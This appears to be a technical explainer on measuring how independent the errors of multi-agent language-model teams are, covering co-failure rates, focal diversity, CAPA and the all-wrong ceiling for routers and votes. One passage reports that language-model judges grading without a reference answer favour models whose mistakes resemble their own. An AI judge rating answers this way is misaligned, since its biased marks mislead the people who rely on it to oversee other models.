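Developers who have an answer key can calculate diversity from the agents' right-or-wrong records instead of their text. This avoids the faults of n-grams and encoders, but most correctness-based measures also depend on how accurate the agents are, so a developer can mistake weak agents for independent ones.

### Five measures on one table

In the first section's table of 100 questions, both agents were right on 70, only the first on 10, only the second on 8, and neither on 12. Those four numbers are enough to calculate five measures.

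| Measure | What it counts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | Questions that exactly one agent gets right | 18/100 = 0.18 |
| Double-fault (co-failure rate) | Questions that both get wrong | 12/100 = 0.12 |
| Joint-correctness diversity | Questions that at least one gets wrong | 30/100 = 0.30 |
| Error-set overlap (Jaccard) | Shared failures as a share of questions that at least one gets wrong | 12/30 = 0.40 |
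| Focal diversity | See below | 0.27 |

Here, two agents disagree when one is right and the other is wrong. Two different wrong answers do not count as disagreement.

Focal diversity starts with the questions that one agent, the focal agent, gets wrong. On these questions, P₁ is the average share of the team that fails, and P₂ is the average chance that two different agents chosen at random both fail. The focal agent's score is 1 − P₂/P₁, and the team's score is the average over its agents. The first agent in the table fails alone on 8 questions and together with the second on 12. P₁ is therefore (8 × ½ + 12 × 1)/20 = 0.80, P₂ is 12/20 = 0.60, and the score is 0.25. The second agent scores 0.29, so the average is 0.27. For two agents, the score ranges from 0 if they always fail together to 1 if they never do.

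Two identities connect the first three measures. Joint-correctness diversity is disagreement plus co-failure:

0.30 = 0.18 + 0.12

The average error rate is co-failure plus half the disagreement, because a shared failure counts against both agents and a separate failure against only one. The average accuracy in the table is 0.79, so

1 − 0.79 = 0.12 + 0.18/2

The first identity shows that joint-correctness diversity wrongly counts shared failures as diversity. Two agents that were wrong on every question would get the maximum score of 1. The second identity shows that, once the average accuracy is known, disagreement and co-failure can each be calculated from the other. At 79% average accuracy, a co-failure rate of 12% always goes with disagreement of 18%, and a rate of 10% with disagreement of 22%. Both identities also hold for larger teams if the measures are averaged over all pairs.

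Researchers had doubts about such measures long before language models. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, studied ten of them in four experiments. They noted proven links between diversity and accuracy in some special cases, but their results made them doubt that the measures help in building real ensembles. Shipp and Kuncheva had earlier compared ten measures with ten ways of combining classifiers. Only double-fault and a measure of the questions' difficulty correlated reasonably well with majority-vote accuracy, which did not surprise them because both measures are indirectly connected to accuracy.

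### An audit of 31,900 teams

In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, Donghwan Kim (2026) tested all five measures on 30 language models, from Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Kim then calculated the gain for all 31,900 possible teams of two, three or four models. A team's gain is the accuracy of its majority vote minus that of its best member.

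In every team, at least one other member correctly answered a question that the best member got wrong. Yet a three-model vote beat the best member in only 9.98% of cases. This comparison slightly favours the best member, because Kim picked it on the same questions used to score the vote. Picking it on half of the questions and comparing on the other half raised the figure to 18.71%. Both figures are weak evidence about how independent the models' errors are, because beating the best member is a demanding standard and many of these teams combined strong models with weak ones. It is more useful for a developer to know which measures predict the gain from voting.

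| Three-model teams | Share of variation explained by accuracy | Rank correlation with gain | Rank correlation with gain, accuracy held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint-correctness diversity | 98.9% | −0.650 | +0.339 |
| Disagreement | 92.2% | −0.667 | +0.292 |
| Co-failure rate | 85.7% | −0.449 | −0.432 |
| Error-set overlap | 56.4% | +0.537 | −0.226 |
| Focal diversity | 45.2% | −0.537 | +0.049 |

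Differences in capability mostly explain why, in the plain correlations, disagreement goes with worse votes and overlapping errors with better ones. A team with weak members makes more errors of every kind, so its members disagree more often, and its vote falls further below its best member because the weaker models outvote the stronger one. Joint-correctness diversity ranks the teams almost exactly as one minus their average accuracy does, with a rank correlation of 0.991, so a developer who used it to select the most diverse teams would in effect be selecting the least accurate.

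Kim controlled for capability by holding fixed the best member's accuracy and the team's average. Four of the five correlations then changed sign, and only the correlation for co-failure rate stayed negative throughout. The new positive correlations are fragile. The correlation for joint-correctness diversity shrank from +0.339 to +0.092 when the control allowed for curved relations, and to −0.006 in a pool of 16 models. For focal diversity, the correlation was +0.049 with three models and −0.138 with four.

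A developer who knows the agents' accuracy can learn as much from disagreement as from the co-failure rate, despite the co-failure rate's stability. In an ordinary linear analysis that holds average accuracy fixed, the second identity gives the two measures equal and opposite correlations with the gain. The correlations in the table differ in size (0.432 and 0.292) because Kim used ranks, which do not preserve the identity.

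The strength of the relation also varied with the set-up. Kim's estimates for the co-failure rate mostly ranged from −0.18 to −0.57, but the estimate was −0.04 among nine models from Chinese developers. The estimate was about −0.2 on questions that were hard for other models, compared with −0.75 to −0.86 on easier ones. Co-failure on half of the questions also poorly predicted which three-model teams would beat their best member on the other half, with an AUROC of 0.597 (guessing gives 0.5).

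Kim's audit did not test text diversity scores, because all five of its measures use the answer key. But a text score could mislead in the same way. If weaker models write more varied text, the score will correlate with a vote's accuracy even if it contains no information about shared errors.

### From pairs to whole teams

Even after controlling for accuracy, measures averaged over pairs do not show how failures are distributed across a whole team, as Kaniovski's three voters showed. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Josef Chen (2026) studied the all-wrong rate, β, the share of questions that every agent gets wrong. Many systems output one of the agents' answers, whether by taking a vote, sending each question to the agent most likely to answer it correctly (routing), or trying a cheap model first and a stronger one if necessary (a cascade). None of these systems can be right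 on a question that every agent gets wrong, so their accuracy cannot exceed 1 − β, the co-failure ceiling. For the two agents in the table of 100 questions, this ceiling is 88%. The ceiling does not apply if the agents can write a new answer after seeing each other's work.

With three or more agents, pairwise correlations do not determine β. Chen proves this with a four-question example in which agents A, B and C work in either of two teams.

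| Question | Team X | Team Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All right | All wrong |
| 2 | Only A right | Only A wrong |
| 3 | Only B right | Only B wrong |
| 4 | Only C right | Only C wrong |

In both teams, every agent is wrong on two of the four questions, and every pair is wrong together on exactly one. That is the number expected from independent errors, so every pairwise correlation is zero. But the all-wrong rate is 0% in team X and 25% in team Y, so a perfect router would answer all four questions correctly with team X and only three with team Y.

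For a majority vote, the order is reversed. Team X's majority is right only on the first question, while team Y's is right on the other three. The reason is a simple identity for three agents. The vote fails when at least two of them fail. Adding up the co-failure rates of the three pairs counts a question once if two agents miss it and three times if all three do, so

vote's error rate = 3 × average co-failure rate − 2 × all-wrong rate

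This gives 0.75 for team X and 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25 for team Y. At a given average co-failure rate, a vote does better if the failures are concentrated on questions that every model misses, because two failures are enough to lose a question and a third changes nothing. This probably helps explain why, in Kim's audit, the all-wrong rate correlated at only −0.101 with the gain from voting after controlling for accuracy. The all-wrong rate is therefore the right measure for a router, but not for a vote.

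Chen measured this rate for 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 MATH-500 problems, or 5.2%, with a 95% interval from 3.0% to 8.1%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between all pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. The best single model scored 83.6%. Picking a correct answer whenever any model gave one would have raised that by 11.2 points, to 94.8%.

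In practice, routers may achieve little of the possible gain. On a mix of easier tests with 15 models, Chen trained a router that achieved about 9% of it, with an uncertainty interval that included zero. When GPT-5-mini chose which model should answer each question, it always chose the best single model.

The all-wrong rate depends heavily on the format of the questions. In a set of 130 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, no question was missed by all 52 models. When Chen removed the options and asked 18 models for free-text answers, all 18 failed on 10 of 79 questions (12.7%). The smaller number of models may account for part of the increase, but multiple choice also makes it very likely that at least one model will guess correctly. If 52 models guessed at random among four options, all of them would be wrong on fewer than one question in a million. A low all-wrong rate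 on a multiple-choice test is therefore poor evidence that the models have complementary knowledge. The free-text rate also depended on the marking rule, ranging from 3.8% under the most lenient to 24.1% under the strictest.

### Allowing for unequal accuracy and different mistakes

A low correctness correlation, φ, can also give a false impression of independence when one agent is much weaker than the other. Suppose one agent answers 90% of questions correctly, another answers 60% correctly, and the weaker agent misses every question the stronger one misses. The weaker agent can never correct the stronger one, yet φ is only 0.41, the highest value possible with these accuracies.

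Ali (2026), in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, therefore divides φ by its maximum. For the table of 100 questions, this gives 0.46/0.94 = 0.49. If p is the stronger agent's accuracy and q the weaker one's, the share of questions that only the weaker agent gets right is

q × (1 − p) × (1 − adjusted φ) = 0.78 × 0.20 × 0.51 = 0.08

The second agent could correct the first on these eight questions, but it could overrule a right answer on ten others. The difference between these counts equals the difference in how many questions the two agents answer correctly, so a less accurate second agent always has more chances to overrule a right answer than to correct a wrong one.

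Ali tested this on pairs of models drawn from ten open models, combining each pair's answers in a weighted vote. Unadjusted φ explained at most 9% of the variance in how much adding the weaker model improved on the stronger model alone. Adjusted φ explained 67% on the main set of science questions. A formula that also used the two models' accuracies gave the most stable predictions across three datasets, including one of digital forensics tasks.

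Dividing by the maximum still does not separate two agents that give the same wrong answer from two that make different mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that does, called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). It has the form

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

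Observed agreement is the share of questions on which both agents give the same answer, right or wrong. Chance agreement assumes that the agents err independently and pick among the wrong options at random. With p and q as the two accuracies and m options per question, it is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)/(m − 1)

In the table of 100 questions, both agents were right on 70. Suppose each question has four options, and the agents chose the same wrong option on 9 of the 12 questions that both missed. Observed agreement is 0.79 and chance agreement is 0.624 + 0.044/3 = 0.639, so CAPA is 0.42. If they had chosen the same wrong option on 4 of the 12, CAPA would be 0.28. φ is 0.46 in both cases because each agent gets the same questions right and wrong.

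CAPA can also use the probability that a model gives each option. Observed agreement is then the chance that two models would choose the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. Goel and colleagues give the example of two models that split their probability 49–51 and 51–49 between two options. Their top choices differ, but their probabilities are almost the same. If agents write out their reasoning, a developer can estimate these probabilities by running each agent several times and recording how often it gives each answer.

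CAPA's main weakness is that it treats all wrong options as equally likely to be chosen. The chance baseline in the comparison of 38 models avoids this. CAPA also combines agreement on right and wrong answers into a single number, so it should supplement the co-failure rate rather than replace it.

### Questions, runs and conclusions

To measure independence, a developer first needs questions that resemble the agents' real work and have known answers. With 100 questions, a co-failure rate of 12% has a 95% interval of about 6% to 19%, and a φ of 0.46 has one of about 0.25 to 0.67. Both intervals are wide, and using 400 questions would roughly halve them.

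Each agent should answer every question several times, because a single run cannot distinguish an agent that always fails a question from one that fails it half the time. As in the comparison of 38 models, the developer can pair each of one agent's answers to a question with each of the other agent's answers to it, find the share of pairs in which both are wrong, and average that share over all questions. To compare an agent with itself, the developer should pair only answers from different runs.

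The developer then extracts each agent's conclusion. For multiple-choice or numerical questions, agents can put the answer on a final line in a fixed format, but some will not comply. Kim dropped every question on which any model's answer was unreadable, which left 356 of the original 500. The dropped questions were harder, with an average accuracy of 65.9% against 79.1% for the rest, so this method can remove many of the shared failures that the developer wants to find. Ali instead keeps unreadable answers as a separate category, which can win a vote but never counts as right.

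The extraction program can also make mistakes. An early version of Chen's program looked for the first letter in an output, which misstated the accuracy of Llama 4 Maverick, a wordy model, by 26 points. If several agents write in the same unusual format, an error like this will look like a shared failure. Checking a sample by hand is therefore worthwhile, especially for questions that every agent appears to have missed.

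For free-text answers, a developer also has to group those that express the same conclusion. The developer can use the mutual entailment test from the semantic entropy method, in which a language model or a smaller trained classifier decides whether two answers imply each other. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) reports that, when checked against hand labels for 300 answers, this method was accurate 92.7% of the time on one dataset and 95.5% on another.

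Other tests found more errors. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compares several methods with a human rater's groupings and reports roughly 80% to 90% pairwise agreement. Grouping by embeddings did about as well as mutual entailment. Embeddings may therefore be useful at this stage, but the developer should apply them to the short conclusions, not the whole outputs.

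Mutual entailment tends to separate answers that most people would consider equivalent. For a question about when a television service launched, Farquhar and colleagues found that it put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different groups, because the year does not imply the full date. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) describes similar failures when answers give the same facts in a different order.

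These errors can bias the results in either direction. If the program treats two equivalent wrong answers as different, measured wrong-answer agreement will be too low and the agents will seem more independent than they are. If the key gives a full date and the program rejects the year alone, two agents that both answered "1998" will appear to share a failure.

Long passages are harder to compare because they may agree on some points and differ on others. Farquhar and colleagues break each passage into separate factual claims before comparing them. If each agent's answer is a single claim, it is simpler to have each agent state its conclusion in one sentence and compare only those sentences.

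A language model can help with marking, but it should have the reference answer. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to judge answers without one. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after allowing for accuracy. Kim and colleagues explain why this happens when one model's answers are used as the key for marking another's. The judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake. A judge without the reference answer would therefore miss many of the errors it shares with the agents. In Chen's free-text test, five judges compared each answer with the reference, and no judge marked its own model's answers. Agreement between pairs of judges, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.73 to 0.92.

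### Comparison with plain runs of the base model

After marking the answers, the developer can calculate each agent's accuracy and, for every pair, the co-failure rate, φ and wrong-answer agreement. Wrong-answer agreement can reveal redundant agents that the developer would not have suspected. Kim and colleagues found that two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, both failed on about 22% of the questions in one dataset and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of these. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

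Because questions differ in difficulty, almost any two agents will fail together more often than they would by chance. If the agents share a base model, a more useful baseline is how often runs of that model without personas fail together.

This comparison is fair only if the accuracies are equal. In the made-up example below, personas lower either φ or the co-failure rate, but not because their errors are more independent.

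| | Error rate of each agent | Co-failure rate | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain runs | 20% | 15% | 0.69 |
| First set of personas | 22% | 15% | 0.59 |
| Second set of personas | 16% | 12% | 0.70 |

The first set lowers φ only because each agent makes some extra mistakes of its own. The agents still fail together as often as before. If the all-wrong rate is also unchanged, a vote among three of them is no more accurate than a vote among three plain runs. The agents in the second set fail together less often because they are more accurate, while φ hardly changes. The developer might do just as well by giving the better instructions to every agent. To find out whether the personas make errors more independent, the developer should compare persona agents and plain runs with similar error rates.

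Chen ran a comparison of this kind between different base models. Six models with accuracies of 74% to 86.5% had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 for repeated samples from the best single model. With three answers each, the mixed team was on average 2.7 points more accurate than the single model, and its advantage ranged from 1.0 to 5.0 points across 60 ways of dividing the samples. On MATH-500, where the correlation between models was higher, the advantage was 2.0 points and not statistically significant. Mixing models of similar accuracy can therefore help, but the gain here was small compared with the drop in correlation.

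The developer should also compare the agents' vote with a vote among the same number of plain runs and with the best single agent. Kim's audit showed that the questions used to pick the best agent matter, so it is better to pick the agent on one set of questions and make the comparison on another.

All these figures need confidence intervals. A standard method is to draw questions at random, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original, then redo the whole calculation on that set. After at least 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Each drawn question must include all its answers, because repeated runs on one question do not provide the same information as new questions. The difference between the personas and the plain runs is best calculated within each repetition. Both answer the same questions, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels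 out.

### How a text score could earn its place

The same data can show whether a text diversity score is useful. This test requires many agents, because three agents form only three pairs. It has four steps.

1. Divide the questions at random into two halves.
2. On the first half, calculate the text distance between every two agents, their accuracies and how often their extracted conclusions differ.
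3. On the second half, calculate how often each pair fails together.
4. Check whether text distance improves a prediction of these shared failures that already uses the agents' accuracies.

Measuring the text score and shared failures on separate halves of the data keeps the score from seeming to predict a shared failure merely because both outputs contain the same wrong answer. Adding the score should also improve a prediction that already uses how often the conclusions differ, since developers can calculate that rate without an answer key too.

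Confidence intervals for this test should come from resampling both the agents and the questions, because each agent appears in many pairs. The text diversity score would be worth using if, among equally accurate pairs, those that wrote more differently on the first half of the questions were both wrong less often on the second half. This reduction would also have to be larger than their differing conclusions would predict.
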